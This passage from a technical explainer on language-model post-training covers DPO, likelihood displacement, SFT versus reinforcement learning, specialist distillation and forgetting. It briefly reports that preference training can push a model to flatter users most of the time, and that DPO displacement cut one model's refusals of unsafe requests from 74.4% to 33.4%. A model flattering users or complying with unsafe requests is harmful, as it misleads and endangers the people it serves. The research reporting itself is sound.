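The two logarithms, called log-ratios, measure how far each response's probability has moved from its value under the reference model. Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratios are +1 for "About 70 °C" and −1 for "100 °C, as it does everywhere". The good answer is now 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the bad one is 37% as likely. The loss is −log σ(0.1 × 2) = −log 0.55, or about 0.60. Before training, when both log-ratios were zero, it was 0.69. The weight on the pair's gradient is proportional to σ(−0.2), or 0.45, down from 0.5 at the start. This weight shrinks as the model separates the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models could degenerate without it.

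The formula for π* also shows how preference training can exaggerate a majority view. Suppose judges prefer "70" to "100" 80% of the time, and the reference model writes each half the time. After SFT on the preferred responses, the model would write "100" 20% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, 4-to-1 odds correspond to a reward difference of log 4. With β = 0.1, the best model multiplies the reference odds by 4¹⁰, so it writes "100" about once in a million responses. With β = 1, it would write "100" 20% of the time, just as after SFT. Pan and colleagues prove more generally that DPO with β = 1 copies the preferred responses if the rejected ones come from the reference model.

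A low β helps when the majority is right. But if 55% of judges prefer a flattering answer to a plain one, the same calculation with β = 0.1 gives a model that flatters users 88% of the time. Real training stops well before this optimum, so the actual effect will be smaller.

In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. The two methods share an optimum only if judges behave as Bradley–Terry assumes and there is enough data. In practice, RLHF's reward model can score new responses as the model being trained changes, while standard DPO trains only on a fixed set of preference pairs.

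### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely:

| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Loss at β = 0.1 | Preferred response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | unchanged |
| +1 | −1 | 0.60 | 2.7 times as high |
| −1 | −3 | 0.60 | 37% of what it was |
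| −5 | −35 | 0.05 | 0.7% of what it was |

This often happens in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where they reproduced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. That was harmless, because the probability shifted to other ways of writing "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

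This happens because responses share parameters. If every answer had its own adjustable score, a training step would raise the preferred score and lower the rejected one by the same amount, and the preferred answer could only become more likely. In a real model, a token's score is the product of that token's vector and the model's internal representation of the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that representation in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction largely cancels what the two words have in common, such as negation, and the remainder may point towards "Yes".

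Longer responses add another problem, because the preferred and rejected responses soon diverge. Training then lowers the probability of a rejected token without raising that of a preferred token at the same position. This reverses the gradient for a demonstrated token, so every other token's score rises in proportion to its probability, and the most likely token gains most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It moves probability from nearly everything else, including the preferred response, to the model's most likely output, and it is strongest when the rejected response is already very unlikely. The preferred response's probability rarely recovers by itself. In the experiments in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it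 in each of the next three.

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to responses that complied.

A common remedy is to add an SFT term for the preferred response, so that the loss rises if its probability falls. In Pang and colleagues' first round, DPO reached 73.1% on the mathematics problems with this term and 61.8% without it. Running SFT before DPO, instead of adding the term, gave only 60.3%. They averaged the SFT term over tokens and gave it a weight of 1. For open-ended chat, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) got the best results with a weight of only 0.03. The best weight may be lower for chat because a prompt has many good responses, so there is less reason to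 copy one closely than there is with a correct derivation.

The SFT term counteracts the fall in refusals without addressing its cause. Razin and colleagues prevented the fall more effectively by removing pairs whose two responses had very similar internal representations. Filtering is probably the better first step for a developer with enough data to discard some, and the two remedies can be combined.

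### Dividing a fixed budget

Raghavendra and colleagues (2025) studied how to split a fixed amount of annotation between demonstrations and preferences, a question InstructGPT left open. They did more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 100 to 20,000 examples for each of four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Each run applied SFT before DPO.

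With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, it usually helped to make a growing share of the examples preferences. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. In mathematics, though, the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

Dropping demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered problems with a bare word or phrase, and DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model made it less likely to write out the steps. Putting less than 10% of the budget into SFT first solved this and improved mathematics scores by 15 to 20%. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, also helped slightly, which fits this explanation. A small number of demonstrations can therefore help far more than their share of the budget suggests,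 because preference training works better when it starts from the model they produce.

For these results, the researchers assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. When GPT-4o produced the data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. The researchers also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Buying preferences after some initial SFT remained the better choice, except when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

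Wang, Verma and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* that the exact split matters less than this might suggest. They tested the same four tasks on models of up to 14 billion parameters. For most tasks, the splits that scored within 10% of the best covered 55 to 75% of the possible range. The pattern also held when they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning, in which automatic checks or reward models scored the model's new responses.

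A tolerance of 10% is generous. If the best split scores 80%, one that scores 72% also counts as near-optimal. This helps reconcile the two studies. Scores rise slowly as data grows, so losing a few points can be equivalent to wasting thousands of examples. The acceptable range also tended to widen with model size, but Wang and colleagues point out that this is partly because 10% of a higher score is a larger margin.

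They advise trying five splits on the smallest model in a family, noting which come within 5 or 10% of the best, and using the midpoint of the range those splits cover for the large model. In their own runs with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method met the 5% tolerance 94% of the time. They tested each model on the task it had trained for, and most runs used at most 15,000 examples, so the advice may not carry over to a general assistant.

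Neither study used expert labour at current prices. If an expert answer costs $200 and a half-hour comparison costs $50, then $100,000 buys either 500 demonstrations or 125 demonstrations and 1,500 comparisons. This 4:1 price ratio is close to the 5:1 ratio included in the simulations, so the mix looks reasonable, but only if experts can judge in half an hour what takes them two hours to write.

Both studies also treat all comparisons as equally valuable. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) observe that human labels often cost much more than extra responses. They propose generating a large pool of responses and paying people to compare only the most informative pairs. They also prove bounds on how the choice of pairs affects a model trained with DPO. Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest leaving out pairs of nearly identical refusals, because training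 on them can make a model refuse less even when the judgement between them is correct.

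## Where supervised fine-tuning sits among the stages

InstructGPT's developers ran SFT once, before any training on preferences. Since then, some developers have run it twice, some have used it to train teachers for a later model, and DeepSeek has trained one model without it. Three published recipes, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, use SFT for quite different purposes.

### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 3 models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports 939,344 prompts for SFT. DPO used 271,409 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model, and RLVR used 29,946 prompts with checkable answers. Lambert's later textbook gives about 1 million pairs and 10,000 checkable prompts, but the paper's counts are more reliable.

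SFT had to provide a foundation in every skill the developers cared about. They first trained a separate model for each skill to see how high it could score, then combined the datasets and adjusted the mixture. Each dataset mostly affected the skill it was meant to teach. Without the mathematics data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Without the safety data, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and most other scores hardly changed. The developers stopped adding demonstrations while the average score was still rising because they wanted to keep the remaining prompts for DPO.

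The SFT model also wrote some of the responses for the preference pairs, and including them improved the results of DPO. The smaller model's scores changed as follows:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
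| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The chat benchmark alone accounts for more than two fifths of DPO's gain in the average. Safety was best right after SFT, and both later stages lowered it. Small differences in the averages may be due to chance, because when Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on the larger model with three random seeds, the averages were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6.

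RLVR, the last stage, used about 3% as many prompts as SFT but much more computation, because the model had to write new responses throughout. For the smaller model, SFT took 192 GPU-hours, DPO took 80 and RLVR took 520.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek gave reinforcement learning a much larger part. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base. The first, R1-Zero, had no SFT. It wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required format. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), converts the reward r of each response into an advantage:

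A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also became longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

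The second model, R1, went through four stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a small set of long chains of thought.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** The reward now included a bonus for keeping to one language.
3. **SFT on 804,745 samples.** About 600,000 were reasoning responses that DeepSeek obtained by rejection sampling from the model of stage 2. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks.
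4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Automatic checks scored the reasoning, and reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

The paper describes the cold-start set as "thousands" of examples, while Lambert's textbook gives a figure of more than 100,000. The lower figure fits better with the rest of the paper, which calls the set small and attributes a fall in reasoning scores to its limited size. DeepSeek built the set by using R1-Zero to generate several responses to each of several thousand prompts, keeping the correct and readable ones, and using DeepSeek-V3 to tidy them. People rewrote some examples in a more conversational style for a model to imitate, then checked the model's output.

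The samples in stage 3 averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled about 4.3 billion. For this training, DeepSeek started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than from the model stage 2 had produced. So the first round of reinforcement learning affected the final R1 only through the demonstrations it supplied.

The scores at each point were:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Final R1 |
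|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Code editing (Aider) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

SFT alone on the filtered responses brought the base model to 78.1 on the AIME, slightly above the 74.0 scored by the model that had written most of them. Code editing improved a lot in stage 3, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes partly to new software-engineering data. The largest gain in chat came from the last stage.

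### Whether a model needs SFT at all

R1-Zero is good evidence that a strong base model can learn to reason about checkable problems without an SFT stage. It scored higher than the finished R1 on GPQA and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 against 78.8).

R1-Zero skipped SFT, but its base model had already seen examples in pretraining. According to the paper, the pretraining text included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models and a good deal of worked reasoning. Nobody had selected these pages as demonstrations, but pretraining uses the same loss as SFT.

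R1-Zero's base model could also solve some of the problems already. If all 16 responses in a problem's group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups will contain at least one correct response, compared with fewer than 2% when it solves the problem once in a thousand tries. A weaker base model could spend most of its training on groups with no correct response.

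DeepSeek restored SFT mainly to make the model's output more readable and its abilities broader, rather than to improve its reasoning. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Because its training had covered only reasoning, it was also poor at writing and open-ended questions. The paper calls the motivation for the cold start "primarily product-driven", because users tend to prefer reasoning in a natural first-person voice. It adds that DeepSeek designed this voice, and that the voice may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

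SFT also helped with tasks such as writing, where DeepSeek had no reliable reward. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of stage 4's 1,700 steps, and relied on demonstrations for much of the rest.

*DeepSeek-R1* also argues that SFT can limit exploration, because solutions written by people often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn. This is plausible, but the paper's results are weak evidence for it. The AIME score fell from 77.9 to 59.0, but the first score is for R1-Zero after all its reinforcement learning and the second is for a fine-tuned base model that had received none. R1 recovered to 74.0 after stage 2, even though all of its training took only 41,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. The cold-start examples also came from R1-Zero's reasoning, not from human solutions. A proper test would give the same amount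 of reinforcement learning to the base model and to a fine-tuned copy.

### Merging specialist teachers

In 2026 several developers began training a separate specialist for each kind of task and merging them into one model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) explains that improving one skill in a single model often makes others worse. Its recipe has three stages. First, SFT on millions of samples produces a general assistant. Separate reinforcement learning runs then produce specialists in search, programming, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. Finally, one student model learns from all the specialists by on-policy distillation, with each prompt going to the specialist in its subject.

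Xiaomi usually adds a reward for the final result to the teacher's score for each token:

A = log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + α × (advantage from the final result)

The constant α sets the weight of the result. When α is zero, the student is trained only to match its teacher. When α is above zero, the second term also rewards the student for succeeding where the teacher would have failed.

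The merged model kept most of what the specialists had learned, but not everything:

| Benchmark | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 (reinforcement learning) | 94.1 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 (reinforcement learning) | 73.4 |
| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 |
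| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The report says this method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, but the last two rows contradict that. On the six benchmarks where the best teacher came from reinforcement learning, the student matched or nearly matched it. On the one benchmark where the best teacher came from SFT, the student closed less than a third of the gap. One possible reason is that SFT had taught that teacher to write things the student rarely wrote, and the reverse KL is slow to pass these on, but one benchmark is not enough to establish this.

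In this recipe, SFT gives the student and the specialists a common starting point. This probably helps, because distillation works best when the teacher and student produce similar text. SFT can also help train the specialists. Lambert describes the general form of the recipe as shared SFT, then SFT and reinforcement learning for each subject, then the merger. In turn, specialists can help with SFT, since earlier ones generated the responses for Xiaomi's general SFT.

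A later Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2.5, was trained with the same range of teachers. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), they include models from SFT, models from reinforcement learning, and a frozen copy of the student. The frozen copy keeps the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs.

Other developers have changed the details. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 had nine specialists and that NVIDIA merged more than ten into Nemotron 3 Ultra in two consecutive rounds. DeepSeek-V4 also had more than ten, and its developers compared student and teacher across the whole vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a model for engineering work, used four teachers and the forward KL. It compared the probabilities of the teacher's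 32 most likely tokens and combined the rest into one category.

There is still no standard recipe for post-training. GLM-5's training also ends with a merger by on-policy distillation, but its developers first ran three stages of reinforcement learning, one after another. This is closer to the older practice of improving one model step by step than to Xiaomi's approach of training specialists in parallel.

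### Choosing where to start reinforcement learning

Developers save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, during SFT and must pick one for reinforcement learning. A stronger starting model often helps, so the checkpoint with the best score is the obvious choice. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on school mathematics, starting from an SFT model and from a stronger model they had made by training it further with DPO. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model had to change more to get there, and stronger starting models usually did better on the test problems.

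The best score can still be misleading, because reinforcement learning needs a mixture of good and bad responses to the same prompt. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n responses include both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose checkpoint A solves 60% of the problems every time and never solves the others, while checkpoint B solves every problem half the time. A has the better score, 60% against 50%. But with GRPO, A learns nothing, because all its responses to a problem get the same reward. Nearly every group of 16 responses from B is mixed, so B could keep improving and overtake A. (Real checkpoints are never this extreme.)

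More SFT can move a model like B towards one like A, because each pass over the demonstrations makes it more confident in one way of answering. Yu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which aggressive imitation raises the SFT score but can destroy the exploration that reinforcement learning depends on. They review several changes to the loss meant to prevent this. One gives more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain. Another raises the probability of the demonstrated token while preserving the relative probabilities of the alternatives, so that the model can still try them later.

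This reasoning suggests some better measures than accuracy on one try. A developer could sample a group of responses to each training prompt and count how many groups are mixed. Pass@k with a large k would also separate the two checkpoints in the example, since A stays at 60% regardless of the number of tries, while B approaches 100%. Validation loss is a poor guide to the quality of responses, but it may be useful here too because overconfidence raises it. If it has started to rise while accuracy is still improving, an earlier checkpoint is worth trying.

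During SFT of MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi tracked the number of parameters with a gradient of zero. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks. A rising count meant that the model was using its sub-networks unevenly, and a falling count meant that it was overfitting. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* calls a stable count essential for the reinforcement learning that follows, but it doesn't compare runs that started from checkpoints with stable and unstable counts.

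### Mixing SFT and reinforcement learning in one stage

If SFT can give reinforcement learning a bad starting point, and reinforcement learning makes no progress on problems the model can't solve, it seems sensible to do both at once. LUFFY and SRFT are two methods that try this. Both were tested on mathematics problems with demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1.

LUFFY adds a demonstration to the group of responses that the model writes itself. If the model fails a problem seven times and the eighth response in the group is a correct demonstration, the demonstration has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Without the demonstration, every advantage would be zero and the model would have nothing to learn from. LUFFY also gives unfamiliar steps in the demonstration more influence by replacing the model's probability π for a demonstrated token with π/(π + λ), where λ is a small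 constant. If λ is 0.1, this makes the objective about eight times as sensitive to a token with a probability of 0.01, and only a tenth as sensitive to one with a probability of 0.9.

SRFT instead sums an SFT loss and a reinforcement learning loss in every batch, weighting them according to how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. A third method, HPT, uses SFT on a problem only when all the model's own attempts fail.

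The papers that introduced these methods reported better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of that advantage to mistakes in the SFT runs used for comparison. They found two software bugs:

- **Lost gradients.** When a batch is too large for memory, the program processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients. With one memory-saving setting, the DeepSpeed library passed on only the gradient from the first piece. Most of each batch therefore had no effect on the model.
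- **Wrong averages.** Some training programs averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results. If one piece has 10 response tokens with a loss of 2 each and another has 990 with a loss of 1, the correct average is 1.01, but this method gives 1.5. Tokens in short responses get far too much weight.

The first bug appeared in DeepSpeed in September 2024 and affected several popular tools for SFT. It did not affect the mixed methods because their developers used different software. Lambert and colleagues had already run into the second bug while training Tülu 3 and avoided it by summing the loss.

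When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mean score on six benchmarks was 48.3 with both bugs, 49.1 with only the averages fixed, 53.4 with only the gradients fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. A separate program without either bug gave 53.8, which is good evidence that the fixes were correct.

SRFT's comparison had a different fault. Its SFT run used one-tenth the learning rate and twice the batch size of the other papers' runs. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT with SRFT's settings, it averaged 48.3, compared with 53.8 under better settings. The better settings cut SRFT's lead over SFT alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

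They then added 500 steps of reinforcement learning to the corrected SFT model and compared it with the published scores:

| Method | Mathematics (6 benchmarks) | Other subjects (3 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

SFT followed by reinforcement learning was clearly better than SRFT at mathematics, the subject of the training data, but SRFT still led by 2.6 points on the science and general-knowledge questions. Nearly three quarters of that lead comes from GPQA, where SRFT scored 46.4 and the two-stage model 40.6. The version of GPQA used has only 198 questions, so a single score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, and SRFT's real advantage may be smaller or larger. Before reinforcement learning, the corrected SFT model scored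 24.6 on GPQA, about what guessing among four options would give, so reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised its score there by 16 points.

The two-stage method also used less compute than some of its rivals. With 50 steps of reinforcement learning at a higher learning rate, it scored 55.6 on mathematics. The whole process took about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY. Running a few dozen steps of reinforcement learning from each SFT checkpoint and comparing the results may therefore be a practical way to choose between them.

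The difference was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B, whose pretraining put less emphasis on mathematics. On five mathematics benchmarks, corrected SFT alone averaged 33.9 and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 43.7, while the best mixed method, HPT, reached 21.5. After SFT, the model solved about 60% of the training problems when reinforcement learning began. With LUFFY, it solved almost none at the start and hardly improved in 500 steps. So R1-Zero's success without SFT probably doesn't carry over to base models that rarely solve the problems they train on.

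Part of the gap on Llama may come from the prompt template, because the scores for SRFT and HPT are from their own papers, which used a simpler one. Limozin and colleagues tested only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them only on mathematics. All the mixed methods started from a base model because their developers meant them to replace separate SFT. A mixed stage might still help a model that has already had SFT done properly, but none of these papers tried that.

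## Memorisation, generalisation and forgetting

After SFT on mathematics, Limozin and colleagues' Qwen model scored near chance on graduate-level science questions. It may have memorised its training solutions, learned a skill that works only in mathematics, or lost knowledge of science. A single low score can't distinguish between these failures, which need different remedies.

### How to measure each one

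*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation as a model's ability to produce near-exact copies of its training examples. One way to measure it is to change the prompt so that the trained response is no longer right, then count how often the model still gives it.

Generalisation is an improvement on out-of-distribution prompts, and forgetting is the loss of an ability the model had before training. *Retaining by Doing* calculates two quantities from a model's accuracy A:

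gain = A(target task, after) − A(target task, before)

drop = average over other tasks of [A(before) − A(after)]

The average drop across tasks can hide large changes in individual skills. If training on mathematics raises a model's science score from 30 to 40 and lowers its translation score from 50 to 35, the average drop is only 2.5 points, although one skill transferred and another got much worse. The drop can also be zero because nothing transferred and the model forgot nothing. It is therefore better to report each task separately, and to treat whether a new skill transfers and whether old skills survive as separate questions.

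### Cards and street directions

Chu and colleagues tested transfer with two tasks. In the first, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B saw four playing cards and had to combine their values into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, as stated in the prompt. A king, a ten and two twos can make 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 under the training rule, but the test rule requires an expression such as 13 + 10 + 2 ÷ 2. In the second task, the model followed instructions for navigating city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

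The researchers first gave the model some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation. These are the scores under the changed rules:

| Task | Shared checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown in an image | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
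| Directions, text only | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Directions, with street images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card scores are the share of hands solved, and the direction scores are the share of individual steps that were correct. Changes in appearance gave a similar pattern. For models trained on black cards, reinforcement learning raised the score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. For models trained in New York, reinforcement learning raised the score on routes around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. This benchmark has only 18 routes, so the scores correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes, and the drop with SFT is a single route.

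During reinforcement learning, the model could also revise a wrong answer after feedback, as it could in the card test, while SFT trained it on single correct answers. Reinforcement learning improved the changed-rule score by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts per hand, and by only 0.48 points when it had one. But SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and feedback still lowered the score, so a lack of practice at revising doesn't explain SFT's collapse.

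Reinforcement learning needed SFT too, because without it the base model's answers were so unstructured that the program couldn't score them, and every run failed. Reinforcement learning also couldn't fix a checkpoint that SFT had overfitted to compass directions. It seems to preserve and extend a model's ability to follow new rules, but not to restore that ability once it is lost.

### A rule that never changes

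Falling scores don't prove memorisation, because a new rule might just confuse the model. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorisation directly in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and reproduced the collapse in nearly every case. Then they built a "fake" version of each test, in which the prompt stated a new rule but the program marked answers by the old one. In Sokoban, for instance, the prompt specified moves numbered 1 to 4, but the program accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right". The fine-tuned models did almost as well on these tests as on the training task, which shows that they could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instructions.

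Every training prompt had stated the same rule, so a model could ignore the rule without raising its loss. When Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the four moves with random words in each example, and varied the values of the face cards, the models did much better on rules they hadn't seen. Their scores fell sharply on the fake tests but stayed high on the original task.

Varied prompts alone didn't prepare models for harder puzzles, such as a larger grid or a fifth card. Demonstrations with a chain of thought helped, and combining them with varied prompts matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, those chains of thought came from a Qwen3-8B model trained with reinforcement learning on each task, so SFT was partly transferring behaviour learned through reinforcement learning.

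This work shows that SFT can teach a model to read a rule if the rule varies across the training data. But the developer has to know which parts of the prompt to vary, whereas reinforcement learning succeeded in Chu and colleagues' experiments even though the rule stayed constant during training.

### Distance from the starting model

When the rule is constant, a model that reads it and a model that ignores it can have the same training score. Many other differences between solutions also have no effect on the training score. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning tends towards the successful solution closest to the starting model, while SFT moves the model towards whatever solution the demonstrations show. If the starting model could read the rule, this would explain why reinforcement learning preserved that ability.

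Suppose a model answers the Everest question correctly in Celsius 30% of the time, correctly in Fahrenheit 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers leaves 75% Celsius and 25% Fahrenheit. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that such filtering gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original, as measured by KL(new‖old), which is 0.92 here. A model that matched correct demonstrations given only in Fahrenheit would be just as accurate, but its KL would be 2.30. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward repeats this kind of filtering in small steps.

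Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, using both reinforcement learning and SFT with dozens of settings for each. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new skill only by making the model worse at old ones, and this loss was greatest when the new skill was mathematics.

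To find the cause, they used a small network that could be trained to completion many times. Its task was to classify pictures of digits as odd or even, and it could answer with any digit of the right parity. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothes. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the digit task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Measures of how far the weights had moved had R² values of only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71.

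To test whether the correlation was causal, the researchers also changed the distance deliberately. They calculated which correct labels were closest to the starting network's own output, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that the choice of responses matters more than the algorithm.

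Another possible reason reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT is that it penalises wrong answers, which SFT never does. But on the chemistry task, reinforcement learning without penalties forgot as little as the ordinary version, and SimPO, a method that penalises wrong answers from another model, forgot about as much as SFT. So the advantage comes from on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues can't explain why a large change on one task damages others, and they tested only small and medium-sized models.

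*Retaining by Doing* reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's correct responses caused the most forgetting, and reinforcement learning caused hardly any. Removing the penalty for diverging from the reference model usually made little difference, so the penalty did not account for the retention of old skills.

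This is consistent with the idea that the forward KL, which SFT minimises, covers every mode, because it covers only the modes in the demonstrations, and these contained only the new task. The paper illustrates this with a simulated distribution that has an "old" and a "new" peak. A model with a single peak lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old peak under the forward KL and 0.70 under the reverse. A model with two peaks, which is more like a language model, lost 0.12 under the forward KL and almost nothing under the reverse, because it could move one peak and leave the other in place.

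In *Retaining by Doing*, SFT on the starting model's own correct responses caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning for the same gain. This complicates the account in *RL's Razor*, which implies that such training should be almost harmless, because keeping only the correct responses gives the correct distribution closest to the starting model's. The proof in *RL's Razor* concerns the distribution that training aims at, and a real run can miss it. For example, Thinking Machines' model got worse after training on its own responses. In *Retaining by Doing*, a learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting but also the gain, even with more epochs. Generating new responses at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially and was more efficient than generating them at every step.

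### A hidden weight in the SFT gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, blame the loss function instead. Their argument rewrites the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled its own responses. For a prompt x and a demonstrated response y*,

∇log π(y*|x) = Σ π(y|x) × [1(y = y*) / π(y|x)] × ∇log π(y|x)

The sum runs over all responses y, and 1(y = y*) is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for everything else. Only the demonstration's term remains, and its probability cancels, which leaves the left-hand side. The right-hand side has the form of a reinforcement learning gradient, an average over the model's own responses, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and an extra weight of 1/π. A demonstration that the model would write 8% of the time gets a weight of 12.5, and a less likely one gets a larger weight. Wu and colleagues argue that this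 weighting makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare responses.

Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token, and treats this factor as a constant when calculating the gradient. The push on the demonstrated token's score changes from 1 − p to p(1 − p):

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push in SFT | Push in DFT |
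|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

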